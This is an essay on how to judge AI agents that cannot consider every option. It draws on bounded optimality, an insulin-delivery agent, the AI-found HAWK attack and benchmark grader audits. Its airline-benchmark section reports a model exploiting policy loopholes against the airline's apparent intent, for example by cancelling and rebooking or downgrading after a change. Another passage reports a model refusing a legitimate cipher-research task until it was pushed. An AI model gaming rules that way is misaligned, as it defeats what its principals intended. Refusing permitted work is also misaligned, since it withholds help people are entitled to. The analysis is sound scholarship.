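HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in very many dimensions. The attack uses a symmetry of one such lattice to recover the secret key. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cuts the expected number of steps from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis recovered a key in a few hours on a single server. HAWK's designers have since withdrawn it from the competition.

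The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised it on managing the project. But human experts had already come close. In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a suitable symmetry could attack the scheme much faster, though they thought it plausible that no other simple symmetry would make this easy. The US standards agency asked for more analysis of the same assumption, but said earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable". Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that van Gent now thinks only one modest step was missing, and that a human reached similar results later the same week.

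The reviewers were therefore rather like the woman at the safe, who knew that one of the combinations would open it but not which one. Nobody could expect a single reviewer with only a few days to try this particular symmetry. We might expect more of the whole field over two years, since, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out, the attack used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics. But the post also argues that too few people have studied problems like this for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. An organisation with access to Mythos and $100,000 to spend on it may have obligations that the post's author, who has neither, does not have.

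AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, provided an early example of a choice that people would rarely consider. Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. So a human can find a move that hardly anyone would play. The figure also doesn't show how many players would overlook a move and how many would consider it and reject it.

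AI systems overlook options too, because they have so many. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible messages of 100 tokens is

100,000^100 = (10^5)^100 = 10^500.

By comparison, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the number of possible Go positions as 10^170. Most of the messages are nonsense, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10^100 sensible messages. A model typically scores each of the 100,000 tokens, selects one, and repeats this until the message is complete, rather than comparing whole messages. Considering a message means looking for reasons for and against it, which is different from scoring a token. A model comes closer to considering messages when it writes out several plans and compares them, but it can do this for only a tiny fraction of its options.

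### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard for machines that cannot examine everything. They started from the classical ideal of perfect rationality. Let f be a rule that assigns an action to whatever an agent has perceived so far. Let V(f, E) be the average value of the results over a set of environments E, weighting each environment by its probability. A perfectly rational agent follows the rule

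f* = argmax V(f, E), over all possible rules f,

where "argmax" means whichever rule makes V largest. In any environment that isn't trivial, no real machine can follow this rule, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock.

Russell and Subramanian therefore compare only programs that a particular machine, M, can run. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

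l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

When the deadline is known and the set of procedures is fixed, for instance, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that will finish in time. Suppose one procedure takes five seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5, and another takes seven seconds and gives an answer worth 0.7. If the answer is due in six seconds, the program should run the first procedure. On a machine twice as fast, both would finish in time, so it should run the second.

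This moves the standard from acts to programs. Russell and Subramanian make this change because designers control programs, which then generate the actions. They compare it to the move from act utilitarianism, which assesses individual acts, to rule utilitarianism, which assesses general policies. The best program for a machine can still do badly on a particular occasion.

A defender of the considerability condition who thinks the rescuers at the mine objectively ought to block shaft A can use the best program only to determine C, the set of options an agent can be expected to consider. The facts would still determine how those options rank. If the right act were whatever the best program would do, ignorance of consequences would also affect what is right. The best program for the rescuers would block neither shaft, so blocking neither would be right.

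### One delivery, four standards

Philosophers disagree about whether AI agents can have moral obligations, but this section assumes that they can. In the example used here, a medical charity uses an AI agent to arrange deliveries and budgets $5 of computing for each one. A flood has closed the road to a clinic where 100 patients need insulin by morning. The value of an option is the number of patients who would in fact get their insulin in time.

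The agent could send a van over the mountains (40), hire a boat (60), or put the insulin on a railway maintenance train (70). It could also ask pharmacies on the clinic's side of the river to release their stock (80), or do that and send more insulin by boat (95). Finally, it could phone a farmer who owns a helicopter (100). The agent can dial the farmer's number, but nothing it can look up connects the farmer with helicopters.

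On $5, the model finds the pharmacy plan in 90 runs out of 100. Tonight it drops the plan too early and hires the boat. The floor reading gives these verdicts:

| Baseline for "reasonable to expect" | Best option in C | Floor | Hiring the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competent human dispatcher | Boat | 60 | Permissible |
| A typical model of its class | Train | 70 | Forbidden |
| This model at its actual budget | Pharmacies | 80 | Forbidden |
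| The best program for the hardware | Pharmacies and boat | 95 | Forbidden |

An advantage of the human baseline is that it stays the same when a developer alters the system. But under it, the agent is allowed to leave 20 patients without insulin even when it would usually have found a way to supply them, just as the standard of a typical adult was too lenient on the retired doctor who had once learned the manoeuvre. It also doesn't specify which human to use. One reviewer of HAWK with a free weekend would set a very different standard from everyone who worked on lattices for two years. And the human baseline rises towards the others once a cheap model can find the pharmacies, because a competent dispatcher would then use one, much as the passer-by in the street would ask the person on the phone.

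Judging an AI agent against a typical model of the same class is like judging a professional by the custom of the profession. It has the fault Judge Hand found in custom, which is that a whole industry may lag behind. The standard would also go out of date quickly. Anthropic says that in one year language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years.

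Judging this model by its actual budget matches the standard to what it can do. But we can't include in C only what it finds in a single run, or it would be excused whenever it overlooked something. In the work on HAWK, one copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible, while a second copy found a way to use it. It is better to ask what the model finds in most runs, as we asked what Alessandra usually remembers.

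What an AI agent can be expected to find depends on how people instruct it. Researchers used Mythos to look for better attacks on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. At first it wouldn't work on the problem, on the grounds that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible. After a few more messages like this and several days of work, the model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. From its first runs alone, we would have concluded that it couldn't be expected to find anything. The baseline therefore has to assume reasonably good instructions, just as we don't judge the self-absorbed passer-by only by what she thinks of when she isn't trying.

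Nobody knows what the best program is. Russell and Subramanian calculate that a computer with eight megabytes of memory could hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and they say they cannot yet identify the best one for chess. They also define a looser standard, under which a program is basically sound if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as any other program does on the original machine. Under this standard, the delivery agent might have to do only as well as the best program could on a machine four times slower. That would be a lower requirement, but we would still have to find out what that program could do.

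Another problem is that the best program depends on the set of environments. If the set contains only tonight's flood, the best program immediately dials the farmer's number. The number is written into the program, so it needs no evidence that the farmer has a helicopter. The floor is then 100, and Wiland's conclusion that nearly every act is wrong returns. To avoid this, we have to include many possible floods, in most of which that number is useless. But then the agent's obligations depend on which floods we include, and Russell and Subramanian's formula takes the set as given.

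This model at its actual budget seems to me the most plausible of the four baselines, because that standard requires the agent to use the abilities it has. It is also the easiest baseline for a developer to manipulate.

### Searching less and searching more

Suppose the developer cuts the budget from $5 to 50 cents. The model now finds only the van and the boat, so the floor drops from 80 patients to 60 and hiring the boat becomes permissible. The flood is the same, and the pharmacies would still release their stock if the agent asked. The agent now owes the clinic insulin for 20 fewer patients because the developer saved $4.50.

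The passer-by who skipped her first-aid course also lowered what others could expect of her, but she reduced only her own obligations. A developer who spends less on an agent reduces the agent's obligations and keeps the savings. The human baseline prevents this, as does the typical-model baseline unless most developers cut their budgets too. Under the best-program baseline, a developer can't reduce the agent's obligations by installing a program that makes poor use of a good machine, but can still do so by renting a worse machine.

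A rising budget causes the opposite problem. If $500 of computing would lead the model to combine the pharmacies with the boat, the floor becomes 95. Using the pharmacies alone, which met the agent's obligation at $5, would now be wrong. This isn't absurd in itself, since we expect more of people who can do more. As the budget grows, C includes more of the agent's options, and an agent that could examine all of them would not need the condition. But if an agent always had to keep searching while it had money to do so, it could not settle on a plan until the money ran out.

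The natural solution is to ask how much searching the stakes justify, using the same kind of calculation as for the man with one finger. Spending another $4.50 to supply 20 more patients is obviously worthwhile. Spending another $495 to supply 15 more probably is too, but it might not be if the same money could help more patients elsewhere. Obligations would still grow as computing became cheaper, but only when further searching was worth the money.

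Part of the effort of a search is checking what it finds. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack, although the model found it in about a week. The attack on HAWK was much easier to check, because people could run it and see whether it recovered a key. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. So an easy search doesn't automatically put an option in C if nobody has the time or resources to check whether it works.

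This solution also creates a problem for the defender. If C depends on the budget the agent *should* have had, an agent with only 50 cents is obliged to do at least as well as the pharmacy plan, which it has almost no chance of finding, and the condition was meant to rule out that sort of demand. But if C depends on the budget the agent actually has, the developer can reduce the agent's obligations at will. Smith's view that people must make the best of a bad situation favours using the actual budget and treating the developer's decision as a separate failure.

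### Whether the duty passes to the developer

The case of the tugs offers a model for this, since Coxe placed the duty to supply working radios on the tugs' owner. The people who send an agent out likewise decide whether it has a search budget. Any developer can be expected to consider how much searching its agents should do, so a larger budget is in the *developer's* C. If the larger budget would have had better consequences than any other option in that set, the developer was obliged to provide it.

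But this duty differs from the one the agent lost. The developer has to pay for a certain amount of searching, and may never have heard of the clinic or its pharmacies. Suppose the model would have missed the pharmacies tonight even on $5, as it does in ten runs out of 100. Then cutting the budget made no difference. As far as this delivery goes, neither the developer nor the agent has violated an obligation, and 40 patients go without insulin although the agent could have supplied nearly all of them. An objective consequentialist avoids this result by saying that the agent ought to have phoned the farmer, but then has to say something similar about almost every delivery the agent makes.

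The duty may also belong to several parties. One company trains the model, the charity may choose how much to spend on it, and an employee writes the instructions. In the work on AES, a few messages from one researcher determined whether the agent gave up or found an attack. Someone who tells an agent to take the first boat it can find is partly responsible if it looks no further. If AI agents have no obligations, only these parties have duties, and the four baselines are at most standards for what people should make sure their systems can do.

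### Regret and reasonable decisions

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, take a different approach. They keep an ideal agent with no limits as the standard and measure how far a limited agent falls short of it. In the notation used here, an agent's regret is

R = v(best of all options) − v(option chosen within budget B).

If the delivery agent uses the pharmacies, its regret is 100 − 80 = 20. If the developer cuts its budget so that it hires the boat instead, its regret rises to 40, so the developer can't improve the agent's record by making it search less. However, Kanwal and colleagues define moral progress as reducing expected regret while the budget stays *fixed*. A developer who never paid more than 50 cents could still make progress in this sense by spending the 50 cents better.

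Their main example is about moderating an online platform with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A planner can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads widely if the connector is sanctioned. In the long run, sanctioning only the extremists has a value of −0.634, compared with −0.955 for sanctioning all three. A planner that looks only two steps ahead sanctions all three because it misses the resentment. Another planner looks far ahead but represents the three people as a single group that it must treat alike, so it cannot choose to sanction only the extremists. Both planners have a regret of about 0.32.

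The first planner does not know the consequences, while the second does not know about an option. If the second planner's budget forces it to group people so coarsely, the considerability condition implies that only the first violates an obligation. Yet both do the same thing to the same people, with the same results. This is the parity objection again, and with the numbers included, it is harder to see why the difference in what they do not know should matter.

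*Bounded Morality* doesn't support the condition. Kanwal and colleagues say limited resources help explain moral failings but do not excuse them, and they say they are not arguing for any particular ethical theory. Limits affect which strategy an agent should use, but the value of its acts still depends on the full facts. An objective consequentialist could accept all of this as an account of how to decide well.

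Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, suggests a standard closer to ordinary reasonableness. By this standard, an agent behaves correctly when its decisions are reasonable given its information and abilities, even if it fails to achieve its goal. Rescuers who block neither shaft therefore act correctly, and so may a delivery agent that searches sensibly and settles for the boat. Like perspectivism, the standard allows for both kinds of ignorance, but Foster is discussing how to specify and check software behaviour and leaves accountability aside. It too is a standard of good procedure, and doesn't identify which act was objectively right.

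Foster also proposes limits that hold whatever an agent is trying to achieve, enforced by a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent that would block unsafe actions. A defender of the floor reading needs something similar, because an agent that searches more widely will also find more things it must not do, such as taking a boat from someone who needs it to escape the flood. The defender has to remove such options before ranking the rest, as in the case of the businessman and his rival.

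Foster also suggests that an agent running out of resources should be able to negotiate for more, and that how much it uses should depend on the value of its goal. This weakens the incentive to search less. A delivery agent with 50 cents and 100 patients waiting can be expected to consider asking the charity for another $4.50, even if it can't be expected to think of the pharmacies. If asking would have led it to the pharmacies in time, then asking was worth 80, and hiring the boat without asking was wrong. To lower the floor to 60, the developer would have to both cut the agent's budget and stop it from asking.

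## An airline-service test in which the model found a solution the graders had not listed

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a solution that a test's designers had not listed. It was playing a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. A passenger with a basic-economy ticket wanted to fly two days later than booked, and the designers expected the model to refuse. Instead, it upgraded the ticket, which made the change possible. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the test counted this as a failure because nobody had anticipated it.

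### The airline's rules and the model's route

The test belongs to a benchmark from the company Sierra. As Barres, Dong and colleagues explain in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a second language model plays the passenger, and the agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of 2,000 reservations. Three of the airline's rules matter here:

- "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
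- Passengers with other tickets can change flights if they keep the same origin, destination and type of trip.
- Unless the passenger has already flown part of the trip, "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". The passenger pays any difference in price.

The model found that it could combine the last two rules. It could first move the passenger from basic economy to economy on the same flights. The ticket would then no longer be basic economy, so the model could change the flights. The booking software doesn't enforce the rules, so the agent has to apply them itself. It also has to get the passenger's explicit agreement before each change.

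*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that to pass an airline task, an agent must leave the database in the right state and give the customer all the essential information. A refusal would have left the database unchanged, but the model changed both the cabin and the date, so it failed however well it served the passenger. SASY, which makes software for enforcing such policies, lists what seems to be the same task on its *Tau2 Airline Benchmark* page and confirms that the booking should end unchanged.

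Anthropic's launch announcement called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", though it added that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking (gaming a rule or objective in an unintended way). Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report on the same model, instead describes the solution as exploiting loopholes against the apparent intent of the policy. The model sometimes cancelled a booking and made a new one, on the grounds that this wasn't a "modification". After an upgrade and a flight change, it could also move the passenger back down to basic economy. Sympathy seems to have played a part, since the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" about a passenger who had to reschedule after a death in the family.

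### Which standard was at fault

Each step of the upgrade route complies with the policy's wording. The rule that comes closest to forbidding it is that agents must not offer "procedures not provided by the user or available tools", but a strict reading of that rule would also stop them from explaining the baggage allowance.

The airline's purpose is harder to determine. Suppose economy costs $60 more than basic economy, and 10 of every 100 passengers will need to change their flights. If passengers must pay for flexibility in advance and all 100 do, the airline earns an extra $6,000. If they can upgrade after their plans change, all 100 can buy basic economy and only ten will pay the extra $60, for a total of $600. An airline might well want to prevent that, but it might also be happy to take $60 from someone who would otherwise pay nothing more. A simulated airline has no managers to ask,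 so the only evidence of its intent is the policy and the answer key.

Other experts read the rules as the model did. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited the airline tasks in the first version of τ-bench for Amazon. For one task, they state the rule for basic-economy tickets as upgrading to economy *before* changing flights, and they accept this in their corrected answer key. In another, they have the agent upgrade a booking to business class so that the passenger can cancel it. Their key also includes several cases of cancelling and rebooking, the other route that Anthropic called a loophole.

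The answer key therefore wrongly presented a disputed reading of the policy as the only one. If the airline wanted to rule out every route to a change, the policy was also flawed. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy said explicitly that it was meant to prevent any path to modification. So the model would apparently follow a stricter rule, but that doesn't settle whether a good agent should have needed one.

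The designers' failure to list the option is weak evidence of whether the model could be expected to consider it. Barres and colleagues had their reviewers look for tasks with more than one solution, so the designers could have been expected to find this one. The model could also be expected to find it, because it had the policy and the two rules are only a few lines apart.

Answer keys can also have the opposite problem of requiring something the agent has no way to identify. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. One customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and only one of them is correct under the key. The agent can consider both cards, so the considerability condition does not exempt it. If one card really were better for the customer, the agent would objectively be obliged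 to use it, just as the woman with two combinations for the safe was obliged to dial the right one. The auditors blame the task instead, as a perspectivist would. But this case may not really involve hidden facts, because nothing except the key makes one card better than the other.

### Tests that reject good answers and accept bad ones

Anthropic also ran its models on a corrected version of the airline tasks, which dealt with the loopholes and several other faults.

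| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 looks no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks but scores ten points higher on the corrected ones. Anthropic advises against using the original airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies.

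Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but others found similar faults. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that errors had limited airline scores to about 70 per cent and retail scores to about 92 per cent. In one airline task, the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation, and the passenger wanted neither, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, and its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a later version, includes corrections from Amazon and Anthropic.

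*Veritas* (2026) reports a wider audit, in which researchers ran test answers through the official graders of several benchmarks to see which ones passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks checked | Faults confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept a near-miss; in 24 more, doing nothing passes the database check |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical answers; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
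| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a corrupted output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 accept a corrupted output |

One biology grader calculated precision using only the genes that belonged in the answer, so adding wrong genes didn't lower an agent's score. The result for doing nothing matters for the airline case because, when the right response is to refuse, the database check can't distinguish an agent that read the policy carefully from one that did no work.

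Coding benchmarks have similar faults. According to *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), test suites that human reviewers have approved still reject working solutions, and incomplete tests let faulty code through. In May 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks. One had asked for a database query in PostgreSQL but tested for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

Errors are less common in some benchmarks. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) reports that physicists reviewed 168 agent runs and found that nine, or about 5 per cent, had been marked as failures despite correct results. Finding these took expert knowledge and a lot of time. A grader can also be consistent but wrong. In an example from *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a grader checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris", so it always accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

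### Four ways to write the standard

The simplest standard for an agent is a list of correct actions. In the airline case, the only action on the list was refusal. Someone could add the upgrade route, but the next agent may find another. Foster points out that current agents can put together courses of action that nobody listed in advance. Even short lists are hard to complete. For a retail task with three separate returns, Cuadron and colleagues replaced a single fixed sequence with five acceptable orders, though three returns can be done in six. Eight independent steps could be done in 40,320 orders.

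Checking the final state avoids this problem because it ignores the order of the steps, but sometimes the order should matter. Suppose the test accepted any economy booking with the new date. An agent that broke the rule by changing the basic-economy flight first and upgrading it afterwards would still pass, because the database would end up the same. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Cao, Driouich and Thomas that between 27 and 78 per cent of agents' reported successes had violated the required procedure.

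A third standard compares the agent with a reference agent. If the reference agent refuses the passenger, we still have to decide whether upgrading the ticket is better or worse than refusing. Counting differences in behaviour doesn't settle this either. Cuadron and colleagues compared runs with successful reference runs and found that, for Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra mismatch in the number of actions that changed the database cut the odds of success by 96 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for actions that only looked something up. These results show where agents fail the test, but the grader checks the database, so it was likely to fail runs with unexpected changes, and the upgrade route makes two changes where the reference makes none.

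The remaining possibility is to combine the floor reading of the considerability condition with limits on what the agent has authority to do. The case of the businessman and his rival already required a set of excluded options. Unauthorised acts can go into the same set, so they are forbidden and don't raise the floor.

Suppose refusing is worth 0, upgrading and then changing the flight is worth 60, and both changing it directly and returning the passenger to basic economy afterwards are worth 70. The model can be expected to consider all four. The verdicts depend on how we interpret the agent's authority:

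| Act | Value | Anything the wording allows | Upgrade allowed if the passenger keeps it | No route to a change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Upgrade, then change | 60 | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Upgrade, change, then downgrade | 70 | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Change directly | 70 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

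Each interpretation leaves exactly one permissible act, so that act is required. If the agent may do whatever the wording allows, it has to use the most evasive route, in which the passenger briefly holds an economy ticket just to escape the rule. This result is a good reason not to equate authority with the literal wording. The middle interpretation is the most sensible if the airline wants passengers to pay for flexibility, and the strictest is right if it wants them to pay in advance.

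The considerability condition doesn't settle which of these interpretations is right, because it only limits what an agent can be required to do. So thinking of a clever route doesn't make it permissible, just as thinking of murder didn't make it permissible for the businessman to kill.

The condition makes a difference only for an agent that couldn't be expected to find the upgrade route. On the middle interpretation, such an agent may refuse, but it may also upgrade the ticket if it happens to think of that, so a fair test would accept either answer. It isn't obvious whether Opus 4.5 could be expected to find the route. When SASY ran the model five times on SASY's version of the task, with only the written policy as guidance, four runs passed. In those four runs, the model may not have thought of the upgrade, or it may have thought of it and decided against it.

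### What agency law can contribute

The law of agency governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and then look for technical ways to satisfy it. They argue against applying the law directly to software. They also argue that developers should train agents to respect duties of loyalty, which current methods leave out. In the airline case, the model was working for the airline but seems to have sympathised with the passenger. A loyal employee can be kind to a customer, but shouldn't help her get around a rule that the employer clearly wants to keep.

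American law also generally expects human agents to act with the care, competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances. An agent's authority depends partly on what she can reasonably believe her employer wants. A competent airline clerk would probably know about upgrades, and if she wasn't sure whether the airline would object to this use of them, she would ask a supervisor.

The model couldn't easily ask what a rule meant. The policy provides no way to do so, and it lets an agent transfer a passenger to a human only when the request falls outside what the agent can handle. The designers left out an option a careful agent would want, much as a developer might stop a delivery agent from requesting a larger budget.

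Reasonable care is therefore a useful model for how agents should interpret instructions. But it gives less support to the considerability condition as an account of the objective ought, because it excuses both kinds of ignorance, as the negligence rules for tugs and doctors do.

Desai and Riedl also recommend building limits into the interfaces through which agents act. The airline's booking software could block flight changes on any ticket originally sold as basic economy. This would work only if someone had first decided what the rule was for, and writing it in code can introduce new mistakes. In SASY's tests, hand-written rules passed all 25 runs across five tasks. Rules that a model translated from the written policy scored 78 per cent on average, mainly because they wrongly treated permission to cancel one reservation as covering another. These are a vendor's results for its own product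 on very few tasks, but the mistake is easy to make.

### Separate scores for the act, the search and the developer

A single score hides most of these differences. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a better procedure for auditing runs scored as failures. Reviewers examined 150 such runs from five benchmarks. They first decided whether the agent had really failed, the grader had made an error, the task was broken, or there wasn't enough evidence to tell. They looked for what went wrong in the agent's process only if the agent had really failed.

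The audit covered only failures, so it could correct the score only upwards. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 runs, and reviewers find that 12 of the 30 failures were grader errors and 5 came from broken tasks. With the broken tasks excluded, the agent succeeded in 82 of 95 runs, or 86 per cent. If the reviewers also check the passes and find that 6 were undeserved, the figure drops to 76 of 95, or 80 per cent.

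In the airline case, one score would cover the act, and whether upgrading the ticket passes depends on what the airline authorised. A second would cover the search, where the model deserves a high mark for finding the route, though perhaps a lower one for not considering why the airline had the rule. A third would cover the people who wrote the policy and the answer key, and it should be low because the two documents conflicted on what the agent was allowed to do.

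Separate scores would also help in the case of the developer who cut the delivery agent's budget, because a low score for the developer would show who was responsible even if the agent scored perfectly. Separate scores take more work, and buyers who want to rank models will still ask for one number. To combine the scores, someone has to decide how much a good search should count when the act was wrong, and they can't settle that by auditing the grader.
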